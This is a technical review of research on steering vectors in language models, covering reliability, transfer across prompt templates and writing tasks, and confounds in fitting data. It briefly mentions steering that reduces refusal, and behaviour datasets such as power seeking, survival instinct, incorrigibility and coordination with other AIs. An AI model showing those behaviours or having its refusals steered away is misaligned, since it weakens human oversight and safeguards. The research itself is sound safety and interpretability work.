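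Relative steerability tended to be higher when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the two sets of instructions, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation between relative steerability and the gap in unsteered logit differences was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. The gap correlated more strongly with the cosine similarity between the vectors (−0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen). Changing how the model is disposed to answer therefore changes the fitted vector fairly predictably, but its effect on how well steering works is less predictable. This is still a problem for anyone who wants to use steering to get a model to do what it wouldn't normally do, because transfer tends to be worse in those cases.

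Relative steerability can't detect a vector that pushes towards the option letters, because the two-option layout never changes and the same letter effect could appear in both the numerator and the denominator. The correlation of 0.891 is therefore evidence that steering transfers to new instructions, but it doesn't show what would happen with other labels, a different writing style or no options. A vector that loses strength under a new instruction also isn't necessarily an artifact.

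Tan and colleagues chose the multiple-choice format because free text is hard to score objectively and because earlier work had found that multiple-choice and free-text measurements generally agree. They checked that "A" and "B" consistently had the two highest logits, which makes the logit difference a sound measure of the choice between letters. The refusal direction whose free-text ratings stayed flat is a reason for caution about using the logit difference to predict free-text behaviour, and Tan and colleagues also list the format as a limitation.

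### Agreement between models

Datasets that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other. The rank correlation between the two models' steerability scores was 0.769 on baseline prompts and 0.586 under changed instructions. Tan and colleagues also found high correlations on baseline prompts when they added Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, since the models differ in size, architecture and training data.

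This agreement could come from a confound in the questions, because the questions and their layout are the same for every model. It could also come from a real difference between behaviours, if some are easier than others for any language model to represent as one direction. The spread between questions was less consistent across models than the average effect, with a correlation of 0.465 on baseline prompts. This suggests that each model's particular response to answer labels and other incidental features also matters.

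### Seven ways of writing the fitting prompts

Tan and colleagues changed the instructions around a fixed kind of fitting question. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) instead changed how the fitting prompts express the behaviour, and kept the test questions the same. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 of the multiple-choice datasets, with 250 fitting examples and 500 test questions per dataset. For each test question, they measured how much steering at a strength of 1 changed the logit difference, and counted the question as anti-steerable if the change was negative.

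A fitting prompt could contain three ingredients:

- an answer letter or word already filled in after the question;
- an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour;
- five worked examples that show the behaviour or its opposite.

Including or omitting each ingredient gives eight combinations. Omitting all of them would make the positive and negative prompts identical, which leaves seven usable combinations. Braun and colleagues read the activations at the answer when it was filled in, and otherwise at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

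All seven types of prompt produced vectors that worked on average, and none was clearly best. But the vectors were unreliable for every type, with 29% to 43% of test questions anti-steerable, depending on the type. This share varied more across datasets, from 3% to 50%. On the six least steerable datasets, about half of the questions were anti-steerable, and some types of prompt had a negative average effect.

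Cosine similarities between vectors from different types of prompt ranged from 0.07 to 0.86 and were highest between vectors from very similar prompts. Braun and colleagues think that where they read the activations explains some of the difference, because producing an answer letter requires different computations from producing the token after it.

The instruction-only prompts provide some evidence that the average steering effect isn't purely a letter artifact. Neither the positive nor the negative prompt has an answer filled in, so the vector can't contain the difference between having read "A" and having read "B". It still steered about as well on average as the vector from filled-in answers, though it wasn't much more reliable.

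In Braun's master's thesis, which extends this work, the vectors from different types of prompt mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs. The correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and the vector from worked examples alone correlated negatively with many of the others. So two vectors with the same average effect may help on different questions.

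Vectors would show this pattern if they shared a behaviour component but carried different confounds. They would also show it if they were different straight-line approximations to one curved representation, the explanation Braun prefers.

Braun also concludes that unreliability comes from how the model represents the behaviour, not from the wording of the prompt. The experiment supports this only for the wording of the prompts used to fit the vectors. It did not test whether a vector carries over to differently worded test prompts, because every test question had the same two-option layout and ended just before the answer. Braun acknowledges that this may have favoured vectors fitted on that layout.

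### Predicting success from the fitting activations

Braun and colleagues tested whether two measures of the activations could predict which vectors will fail, which would let researchers discard those vectors before steering. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference in activations and the final vector $v$. The second is separation, which measures how well the positive and negative activations divide along $v$.

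Across datasets, higher agreement went with larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. Braun's thesis explains the link through cancellation. When the differences point in many directions, averaging them cancels much of their length. For the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as $v$, and for the least steerable it was more than four times as long. If all the differences $d_i$ in a dataset have the same length $L$, agreement follows directly from this ratio:

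$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(d_i, v) = \frac{\lVert v\rVert}{L}$$

Ratios of 2 and 4 would therefore mean average cosines of 0.5 and 0.25. The real differences vary fairly little in length, so these figures should be roughly right.

Some of the correlation between agreement and effect size is probably due to vector length. Braun added each vector at its natural length, with a strength of 1. The formula shows that low agreement makes the vector shorter, so the model gets a smaller push, and the effect would shrink even if the direction were just as good. Vector length less easily explains the link with anti-steerable questions, because reducing a small push makes its effect smaller without changing its sign.

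For separation, Braun and colleagues projected the activations onto the line through the positive and negative averages and calculated the discriminability index:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages of the projected positive and negative activations, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 apart, $d'$ is 4 when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 1 when both are 2. For two normal distributions with equal spread, these values of $d'$ correspond to AUROCs of about 0.998 and 0.76. A higher $d'$ was also associated with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

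How well the activations separate depends on the line along which separation is measured. Braun repeated the analysis with linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the line that best separates two groups given their spread. Along that line, the positive and negative activations didn't overlap even in an example dataset that was hard to steer, and $d'$ didn't correlate significantly with $d'$ along the steering direction. The clean split isn't surprising, since Braun used 1,000 activations with 4,096 numbers each and measured separation on the same activations used to fit the line. With fewer points than dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups, even if the labels are random.

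### Agreement can come from the prompt

Braun's comparison of prompt types appears to include a real case of a confound raising agreement. Prompts with an instruction had much higher agreement than prompts with only a filled-in answer. For instruction prompts without a filled-in answer, vectors computed from just 10 pairs had cosine similarities above 0.95 with the full-data vector on most datasets.

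These vectors were not clearly better, so agreement does not guarantee reliable steering. A likely reason is that every pair in a dataset contrasts the same encouraging text with the same discouraging text, so part of each difference comes from that wording. A filled-in letter lowers agreement when the letters are balanced, because its effect on the difference changes sign from question to question.

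Agreement is thus useful for comparing datasets that share one type of prompt, but much less useful for choosing between types. Braun argues that the letter bias found by Tan and colleagues is one case of the broader problem of disagreeing differences. Disagreement can't fully explain the unreliability of steering, since the instruction prompts removed much of the disagreement and steering remained unreliable. The geometric results are good evidence that some behaviours are hard to steer with a single vector, but they don't indicate whether a particular vector is an artifact. Braun also notes that these results are correlations, which may have a common cause.

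### A null result on 50 behaviours

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion about separation. They built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, harmful tendencies, formatting habits, character types such as pirates, and public figures such as Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they combined five encouraging and five discouraging prompts with 20 questions. They added the vector at layer 15 and had GPT-4.1 score the model's free-text answers for the trait from 0 to 100. The correlation between separation and the average trait score was −0.045, and separation explained 0.2% of the variance.

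| | Braun and colleagues | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Gap between averages, divided by spread | Gap between averages, without dividing by spread |
| Outcome | Change in logit difference on two-option questions | Trait score of free-text answers after steering |
| Strength | 1 | 1 to 20 |
| Model | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Finding | Separation predicts success | Separation doesn't predict success |

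The difference in how they measure separation could alone change the result. Suppose one behaviour has a gap of 10 between its averages and a standard deviation of 10, while another has a gap of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The first behaviour ranks higher by raw gap, but the second ranks higher by $d'$, which is 1 for the first and 4 for the second.

It isn't clear that Bas and Novak measured separation in the activations. They describe the quantity in one place as the difference between positive and negative activations, and in another as the difference in trait scores between the positive and negative examples used to build the vector. The second version would measure how well the prompts brought out the trait rather than how the activations are arranged.

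Bas and Novak also use a different outcome, the score after steering, whereas Braun and colleagues subtract the unsteered result from the steered one. A model that is already agreeable will score highly on agreeableness even if the vector does nothing. The average steered score was 90.8 for personality traits and 51.4 for public figures, and a gap that large between kinds of behaviour could easily hide a modest effect of separation.

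The null result is therefore consistent with the findings on $d'$, but it shows that a large raw gap is no reason to expect good steering. Another of their experiments supports this. For a vegan persona, building the vector from more examples made the raw gap smaller but allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed. Sampling error probably explains this, since it lengthens a vector built from few examples without making it more accurate.

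Bas and Novak's failures are evidence that steering is unreliable, but not that artifacts are to blame. Their outputs have no answer letters, so letter bias can't be responsible, and they didn't compare templates. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with ordinary prompting, so steering too strongly probably damaged many answers. Bas and Novak suggest another cause, which is that a single vector can change how a model talks but can't supply the biographical facts needed to impersonate Marie Curie.

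Researchers could test the two results against each other by calculating $d'$ and directional agreement for the same 50 behaviours and comparing both with the change in trait score from the unsteered model. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) compares steerability with a range of separation measures across datasets and layers, but it measures steerability with the same logit-difference slope as Tan and colleagues, so it does not cover free text.

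## Transfer to new templates and new writing tasks

Tan and colleagues changed the instructions around their questions but kept the two-option layout, so a direction that depends on that layout could still have done well. One way to detect such a direction is to fit it on one template and use it to steer prompts written in another. Doing this for every pair of templates gives a transfer matrix, where the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the result of steering prompts in template $j$ with a direction fitted on template $i$.

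### Reading a transfer matrix

This table shows invented accuracies for two tasks with three templates each. Without steering, the model gets 20% of the answers right on every template.

| Fitted on | Task 1, tested on A | Task 1, tested on B | Task 1, tested on C | Task 2, tested on A | Task 2, tested on B | Task 2, tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
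| B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

Accuracy averages 0.80 for both tasks when the fitting and test templates match (the diagonal entries). Across the other six entries, it averages 0.77 for task 1 and 0.24 for task 2. Steering on task 2 raises accuracy by 0.60 on the fitting template but by only 0.04 on the others.

The unsteered accuracy matters as much as the gap between templates. If the model got 70% of task 1 right without steering, steering would add 10 percentage points on the template used to fit the direction and 7 on other templates, so the 3-point gap would be 30% of the benefit.

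If every entry in a row is low, including the diagonal one, that row's template produced a poor direction. If every entry in a column is low, prompts in that column's template are hard to steer. A direction tied to its template gives a row that is low except for a high diagonal entry.

### Twelve word tasks, eight templates each

Nadaf measured transfer between templates on 12 small tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, a country's capital or a verb's past tense. Each task had eight templates, which makes 56 ordered pairs of different templates. Across six models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B), this gives 4,032 pairs.

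For each template, Nadaf fitted the direction on 15 questions, each asked once with five worked examples and once without. Nadaf then tested whether the right answer appeared in the first few tokens after a bare prompt. On base Llama, five tasks had an accuracy above 0.5 on the same templates used to fit their directions. The last column here is calculated from the other three.

| Task (base Llama) | Unsteered | Same template | Other templates | Share of the gain kept |
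|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.46 | 0.738 | 0.744 | 102% |
| Capitals | 0.08 | 0.665 | 0.632 | 94% |
| Past tense | 0.50 | 0.892 | 0.793 | 75% |
| Plurals | 0.45 | 0.845 | 0.887 | 111% |
| English to Spanish | 0.56 | 0.833 | 0.656 | 35% |

Four of the five stronger tasks lose less than 0.10 or improve, as do the four weaker tasks that passed Nadaf's minimum accuracy of 0.10. The average loss across tasks is also small on the other models, between 0.019 and 0.058. This is good evidence that a direction can still work when the prompt changes from "The capital of France is" to "capital(France) =".

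Spanish is the exception. It loses 0.176, about two-thirds of the benefit of steering. Nadaf blames a few templates that yielded weak vectors. That can't be the whole explanation, because a vector that is equally weak on every template lowers the score on its own template as much as the scores on the others, so it creates no gap between them. At least some of the Spanish vectors must work worse on other templates than on their own.

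Averages can also hide differences between templates. On plurals, six templates scored 1.00 on their own prompts and the other two scored 0.16 and 0.60. The transfer average was 0.887, which is possible only if pairs involving either weak template averaged at least 0.76. A template's own vector is therefore not always the best one for it, and an average gap near zero can combine losses on some templates with gains on others.

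Nadaf found no significant difference between transfer within and across the four groups of templates (natural sentences, symbolic notation, questions and formal phrasing). The largest difference on any model was 0.031, with transfer higher across groups.

### Cosine similarity and the pooling error

The cosine similarity of two vectors can be computed without running any steering, but in Nadaf's pilot on base Llama with three tasks, it had almost no correlation with the accuracy of transfer when the tasks were separated. With the tasks pooled, the correlation was −0.572, which would suggest that the more alike two vectors are, the worse one works on the other's template.

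| Pilot task | Accuracy on own template | Correlation of cosine with transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.573 | −0.152 |
| Capitalising a word | 0.000 | −0.099 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 0.021 | +0.253 |
| All three pooled | | −0.572 |

Steering vectors were more similar across templates on the two tasks where steering failed than on the task where it worked. When all three tasks are plotted together, the two failed tasks form a cluster with high cosine similarity and almost no accuracy, and the other task forms one with lower similarity and moderate accuracy. A line through both clusters slopes steeply downwards, but the slope comes from the difference between tasks and is little evidence of how similarity relates to accuracy within any one task. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data vanishes or reverses within the groups.

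Of the 438 pairs with a cosine above 0.8 and an accuracy below 0.4, only ten came from the opposites task. Nadaf suspects that the failed vectors were similar because they contained mostly leftover formatting, which varies less between templates than the task signal does. The pilot didn't test this explanation, but it fits the theory, since a shared confound makes vectors similar.

In the larger study, the pooled correlation between cosine similarity and transfer accuracy ranged from −0.199 to +0.126, depending on the model. When Nadaf predicted transfer accuracy from the task alone, the task explained 40% to 58% of the variance, and cosine similarity explained at most another 1.1 percentage points. Within single tasks the correlation could be sizeable, but its sign was unpredictable. It was −0.348 for first letters on base Llama and +0.589 for the colours of objects on instruction-tuned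 Mistral.

Some of the larger study's geometric results are unreliable. For base Llama, it lists 4,470 pairs with a high cosine but 6,657 pairs with both a high cosine and poor transfer, which is impossible because the second group is part of the first. It also reports that a vector's accuracy on its own template predicts its accuracy on others, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. The sample sizes suggest that these correlations pool the tasks too, in which case they partly reflect that some tasks are easier than others.

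### How far the template result reaches

Nadaf's fitting method removes much of the template's effect. The prompts with worked examples and the bare prompts use the same template, so anything it adds equally to both cancels in the subtraction. A refusal direction fitted on two unrelated sets of requests lacks this protection. The good transfer is therefore at least as much evidence that careful pairing works as that directions are robust in general.

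The worked examples don't cancel, because they appear only in the positive prompts. Each positive prompt shows the model five questions with short answers, so the vector may contain a general push to answer immediately in a word or two. That push would raise accuracy on every template, even though it has nothing to do with opposites or capitals. Adding the vector from a different task to the same prompts would show how much of the gain is general.

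Each template also names its task, with words such as "antonym" or "capital", so the vector only has to help the model do a task that the prompt already specifies. Steering tended to work best on tasks that the model already did well without it, with correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 across the six models. Someone who steers for honesty usually wants the vector to work on prompts that contain no instruction to be honest and may even include an incentive to lie.

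The reported accuracies are inflated because they are the best over all layers and strengths. They show that a vector works on a new template at some layer and strength, but a user needs to know whether the layer and strength chosen on the old template still work.

Whether there is a useful vector to transfer can depend heavily on the template's wording. Capitalisation had an accuracy of 0.000 on base Llama in the pilot and 0.413 in the larger study, which used the same model with new templates. Within the larger study, "The uppercase version of {X} is" reached 0.90 and "{X} in uppercase is" reached 0.00. The study used each template for both fitting and testing, so we can't tell from these scores whether the poor template gave a bad vector or was just hard to steer.

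Word tasks are also an easy case for steering because they have a small set of right answers and finish within a few tokens. A trait such as honesty has to persist through a long answer, and many different texts could express it. Nadaf's stated limitations include the restriction to short outputs and the lack of templates written to defeat the steering.

### From multiple choice to free text

Transfer looks much worse when the prompt layout changes more. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven word relations from open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in another language and multiple-choice prompts. They used two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. On Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from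 the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even across different relations.

They also steered the models, because angles alone don't show that a vector fails to generalise. Their test prompts mixed examples of a relation, such as opposites, with examples of English-to-French translation, and ended with a new word. Unsteered models tended to translate that word. For "salty", the opposites vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points on Llama 3.1 70B. The vector from multiple-choice prompts instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in the prompts used to fit it began with one. The vector from French prompts made French opposites more likely.

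This doesn't contradict Nadaf's result. Opiełka and colleagues built their vectors from influential attention heads, as Todd and colleagues did, without subtracting a matching set of prompts, so whatever the layout contributes to those heads stays in the vector. Their result is a reason for caution about function vectors built this way, but it doesn't show that a paired difference in activations would also push towards brackets.

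An alternative vector transfers better. It is the sum of the outputs of heads chosen because their outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. The multiple-choice version raised "sweet" by 35 points. These vectors generally had smaller effects than the original ones when the formats matched, and the two selection methods chose almost entirely different heads. Choosing components by their effect on the fitting format can therefore miss the ones that generalise best.

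Raj took paired-difference directions fitted and tuned on two-option questions and used them unchanged on free text. The test covered three behaviours on four models, with 24 prompts per behaviour. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour, without information about which answers were steered.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
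| Sycophancy (flattery and agreeing too readily) | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. It could reduce refusal but not increase it, and hallucination rose whichever way Raj steered. We would expect hallucination ratings to rise in both directions if steering mostly damaged the text and the judge wrongly rated the damaged text as hallucination. Raj didn't check the judge's ratings against human ones, so small differences deserve little weight.

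The change of subject matter probably didn't cause the hallucination failure. Raj applied the same directions to 150 two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and behaviour shifted as intended in seven of eight combinations of model and steering direction. The directions therefore mostly worked on new questions that kept the two-option format.

Sycophancy showed almost the reverse pattern, carrying over poorly to new topics but better than any other behaviour to free text. Raj fitted sycophancy directions on questions about language-technology research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. Across the nine cases with a reliable effect to begin with, the median direction kept only 46.5% of its effect on the new topic. A direction's success on new content is therefore a poor guide to its success on a new task, so the two need separate tests.

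Fitting a direction on written answers rather than answer letters is an obvious remedy. The free-text comparison in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* doesn't measure how much this helps, because every method in it learned from written answers.

### Style traits in summaries and emails

Directions fitted on written answers can still fail on a different writing task. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested directions for 36 style traits on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The traits came from PLUME, a benchmark in which a model writes summaries and emails to suit the preferences of imaginary users. One user wants rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis, and another wants archaic language in the style of a podcast.

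Subbiah and colleagues built the directions with the persona-vector method, using the models' answers to everyday questions such as how to improve at public speaking. For each trait, they then chose between layers 16 and 20 and tuned the steering strength on five questions from the same set. They picked the setting that expressed the trait most strongly while keeping the answers' coherence score at 75 out of 100 or higher.

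Even under these favourable conditions, many traits didn't steer well. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal and informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis were among the ten best traits on both models. Rhymes, screenplays, tweets, question-and-answer format, conditional sentences and third-person narration were among the ten worst on both. How well some traits steered depended on the model, with emojis working well on Qwen and onomatopoeia on Llama.

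Subbiah and colleagues suggest that traits steer best when they resemble the models' usual output and affect the whole text. The second condition fits formal tone but not some other traits. Rhetorical questions and capitalised words appear only in places, and a screenplay format changes the layout of the entire text. Familiarity seems the better explanation, since chat models often produce bullet points and numbered steps but seldom write screenplays.

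They then used the same vectors and settings on 125 summaries and 100 emails. Many traits changed substantially, and more of the large losses were in summaries than in emails. Second-person narration and the use of headers and sub-headers transferred poorly on both models. Tweet style, one of the weakest traits on the original questions, became much stronger on both models.

Subbiah and colleagues plot these changes trait by trait and give no average loss. An average would be hard to interpret because the two settings use different judges and scales. GPT-4.1-mini scored the original answers from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. Some of the apparent loss or gain may come from the change of judge. Both scores, like Bas and Novak's, also omit the unsteered level, and a short summary may look like a tweet even if the vector has little effect.

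They propose that the vectors capture aspects of a trait that depend on the task. This is plausible, but the old steering strength may also be too weak for prompts that contain a long source document and ask for a particular kind of text. Fitting new vectors on summaries would show whether steering can produce the trait in summaries at all.

Each user in the benchmark also has four preferences, which makes the task harder. Applying two vectors together lowered the average trait score by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method of combining them. That test used the original kind of question, so none of the loss came from a change of task. With four vectors applied on the summaries and emails, the average trait score was zero or below for most methods.

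## Experiments that plant or remove a confound in the fitting data

A direction that works on everyday questions but fails on summaries may contain a confound, though the failure could have other causes. To test whether a confound is responsible, a researcher can fit the direction twice, using two datasets that differ in one property and keeping the model, layer, number of examples and method the same. Apart from sampling error, any difference between the two directions, or in how well they steer the same test prompts, must then come from that property.

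It's hard to change only one property of a dataset. If most of the examples come from one topic, for instance, they are also less varied. The most convincing experiments therefore plant a confound and then remove it.

### Planting a topic

Xenos and colleagues planted a topic confound in the fitting data for ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether steering can make a model work a concept, such as dog training, into its answers to unrelated instructions. They sorted the instructions into five topic groups by clustering their activations, then built two fitting sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single group.

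The experiment's basic direction is the average activation for the target concept minus the average of all the concepts' averages. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average.

| Direction | Score, natural mix | Score, 90% one topic | Cosine with the topic direction, 90% one topic |
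|---|---|---|---|
| Unprojected | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Known topic direction deleted | | 0.583 | 0 |
| Projection by Xenos and colleagues | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |

The 0 follows from the deletion itself, and the 0.62 follows from the report that the projection kept 88% of its score.

A cosine of 0.849 means that the topic accounts for 72% of the unprojected direction's squared length. With the vector scaled to length 1, the rest of it, including the concept, has a length of only 0.53. Raising the strength to compensate would also push harder towards the topic, which is likely to make answers less relevant.

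Removing the topic component from the finished vector brought the score back to 0.583, slightly above the 0.565 from the natural mix, so the topic component seems to explain practically all of the loss. This rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that the skewed examples were too similar to each other to give a good direction, because removing that component wouldn't have fixed the problem.

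This is strong evidence that an imbalance in the fitting data can ruin a direction, though the planted confound was easy to remove. Clustering activations finds topics that are already well separated in activation space, and a confound such as a legal tone may not correspond to one clean direction. The experiment also doesn't compare test prompts on the planted topic with prompts on other topics, which would show whether the failure would have gone unnoticed on a validation set with the same skew.

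### How the projection works

Xenos and colleagues designed the experiment to support their own method, Contrastive Covariance Steering. The method is meant to remove unknown confounds by using examples of other concepts.

It starts with the average activation $\mu_c$ of each class of examples, where a class is one concept. The average of these class means is the grand mean $\mu_G$, and the target's displacement from it is

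$$\delta_t = \mu_t - \mu_G$$

This displacement is the unprojected direction in the table. The next step is to compute a scatter matrix for every class, which records how far and in which directions its activations lie from the grand mean:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_i (h_{c,i}-\mu_G)(h_{c,i}-\mu_G)^\top = \Sigma_c + \delta_c\delta_c^\top$$

Here $\Sigma_c$ is the spread within the class, and $\delta_c\delta_c^\top$ comes from the displacement of the whole class. For any direction $u$ of length 1, $u^\top S_c u$ is the class's average squared distance from the grand mean along $u$. The method then subtracts the average scatter of the other classes, multiplied by a weight $r$, from the target's scatter:

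$$A_t = S_t - r\,\overline{S}_{\text{other}}$$

A direction $u$ has a high value of $u^\top A_t u$ if the target's activations lie far from the grand mean along it and those of the other classes don't. The $k$ leading eigenvectors of $A_t$ are the $k$ perpendicular directions with the highest total. With these as the columns of a matrix $W$, the steering direction is the part of the displacement that lies within them:

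$$v_t = WW^\top\delta_t$$

The weight $r$ can determine whether the method treats a topic as part of the concept. Suppose a topic adds a vector of length $a$ to the activations, and that it appears in 90% of the target's examples and 20% of every other class's. With many classes, the grand mean is at about $0.2a$ along the topic direction. The target's average squared distance from it is then $0.9 \times (0.8a)^2 + 0.1 \times (0.2a)^2 = 0.58a^2$, and the other classes' is $0.16a^2$. The topic direction has a value of $(0.58 - 0.16r)a^2$, which is positive when $r$ is below about 3.6. At $r = 1$, the method would treat this topic as part of the concept.

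### When the projection removes part of the behaviour

The projection can also remove part of the behaviour if other classes vary along the same direction. Anger, contempt, disgust and sadness are all unpleasant, so if anger is the target, the scatter of the other three penalises any component that represents unpleasantness. The scatter of happiness adds to this penalty, because the distances from the grand mean are squared and it doesn't matter which side a class is on. A strong enough penalty would leave only what distinguishes anger from the other emotions.

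Two of the paper's results suggest that this is a practical problem. In an AxBench test that varied the number of other concepts, most of the benefit came from the first five to ten. The score peaked at 20 and fell at 50, and Xenos and colleagues suggest that a larger pool brings in noise or correlated concepts. Their tuning on seven emotions and three models also set $r$ to 0 for five of the 21 combinations of emotion and model. This setting removes the penalty for directions shared with other classes, so any gain in those cases must come from something else, such as removing noise.

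Many steering datasets have only two classes, the behaviour and its opposite. The grand mean is then halfway between the two class means, so their displacements are equal and opposite, and $\delta_c\delta_c^\top$ is the same for both. At $r = 1$ these terms cancel, leaving

$$A_t = \Sigma_+ - \Sigma_-$$

The gap between the two averages, which the researcher wants to capture, then doesn't affect which directions the method keeps. The method can still help. On TruthfulQA, where the examples are truthful and untruthful sentences, it scored 89.3 on Gemma 2 9B with $k = 32$ and $r = 1$, compared with 84.8 for a difference in means and 79.5 without steering. If those are the only two classes, the method must have helped for some reason other than the one in its derivation.

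The wider results favour the method. On AxBench with Gemma, a difference in means scored 0.48, while the projection scored 0.70 with the same $k$ and $r$ for every concept and 0.84 with both tuned for each concept. Xenos and colleagues also chose the strength for every method by its score on the evaluation prompts, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic. Twenty-three people rated 296 answers and ranked five methods in the same order as the language model did.

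Xenos and colleagues passed their directions for date-related programming on Qwen3 8B through the model's output step to find the words each direction makes more likely. The top words for the difference in means were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", whereas the projected direction gave pieces of code for handling dates and times. The projected direction is cleaner in this one chosen example, but the test doesn't measure what the model writes when steered.

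### Replacing part of the fitting pairs

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, corrupted the fitting data by replacing a share of the pairs. They used six behaviours with two-option questions, including power seeking and survival instinct, on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For each behaviour, they fitted the direction on 800 pairs and tested it on 200. They tuned the steering strength on the direction fitted to clean data and kept it fixed, so corruption that shortened the vector also weakened the steering.

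Steering mostly survived changes to 10–20% of the pairs, but larger changes could do serious damage, depending on what replaced the originals. Random strings of characters had little effect. Swapping the positive and negative labels did more harm. If the original average difference is $v$, swapping the labels in a share $p$ of the pairs should change it to $(1 - 2p)v$. The vector would then keep its direction but only 60% of its length at a share of 20%, and 20% of its length at a share of 40%. Anderson and colleagues did find that the length shrank considerably while the angle changed little, and they note that retuning the strength would repair almost all of this damage.

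Mixing in pairs from another behaviour also changes the direction. If a share $p$ of the pairs comes from the other behaviour, the resulting vector is $(1-p)v_1 + p\,v_2$, where $v_1$ is the original behaviour's vector and $v_2$ is the other's. The vector for coordinating with other AIs has a cosine of −0.67 with the one for incorrigibility (resisting correction). If the two vectors are equally long, replacing 30% of the coordination pairs with incorrigibility pairs gives a vector 0.55 times as long as the original, with a cosine of 0.91 to it. The power-seeking vector has a cosine of +0.80 with the coordination vector, and the same calculation gives a vector 0.96 times as long as the original, with a cosine of 0.98 to it.

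In the experiments, pairs from an opposed behaviour generally weakened the intended effect and pushed the model towards the planted behaviour. Pairs from a similar behaviour had smaller, less consistent effects on the intended behaviour and sometimes improved steering, but they still generally shifted the planted behaviour.

Anderson and colleagues then replaced the ordinary average with a robust one, which gives less weight to activations far from the central bulk. This restored most of the lost performance, except at very high levels of corruption or when the planted behaviour resembled the intended one. Most other robust averages they tried didn't help.

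A robust average gives less weight to unusual examples, which makes it a poor remedy for the confounds that produce artifact directions. In the 90% topic set, the unusual examples are the 10% without the planted topic, so giving them less weight would make the imbalance worse. If a layout appears in every positive example, the layout makes none of them unusual, so a robust average would not remove its effect.

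### Pairs that differ in one slot

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) tried to remove confounds from the start. They studied three reasons for a model to abstain, or withhold an answer: the question is ambiguous, it concerns something the model can't know about, or the request is harmful.

For each reason, they compared two ways of building the fitting data. The first collects positive and negative examples independently, as earlier work on the refusal direction did. The second uses what they call slot-flipped pairs, in which both prompts share a template and differ only in the phrase that should make the model abstain. For example, a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock becomes a request for one on drafting a weekly meal plan. Another language model, Kimi K3, found the phrase to replace and wrote the new version.

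Itai and colleagues fitted each direction on 64 pairs and tested it on 128 other slot-flipped pairs, mainly with Qwen3 4B. A judge model decided whether each written answer was an abstention. They rescaled all the directions to the same length.

The slot-flipped directions changed abstention more for all three reasons, whether Itai and colleagues added or subtracted them. They had a noticeable effect even at low strengths. Random directions had no clear effect. The model already refused every harmful test request without steering, so adding the harmfulness direction could increase abstention only on the harmless requests.

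In the comparison for ambiguous questions, both versions of the fitting data draw on the same collection of questions, but slot-flipped pairs still did better. This suggests that mismatched content can weaken a direction even when the positive and negative examples come from the same source.

But the test favours the slot-flipped directions because its prompts were also slot-flipped, unlike those used to fit the independently sourced directions. Some of the advantage may come from this match. Itai and colleagues say that generalisation beyond this kind of data remains untested, so the experiment doesn't show which direction would work better on requests that people write naturally. Testing both directions on both kinds of prompt, plus a third kind that neither was fitted on, would separate the benefit of clean pairs from the benefit of fitting and testing on the same kind of prompt.

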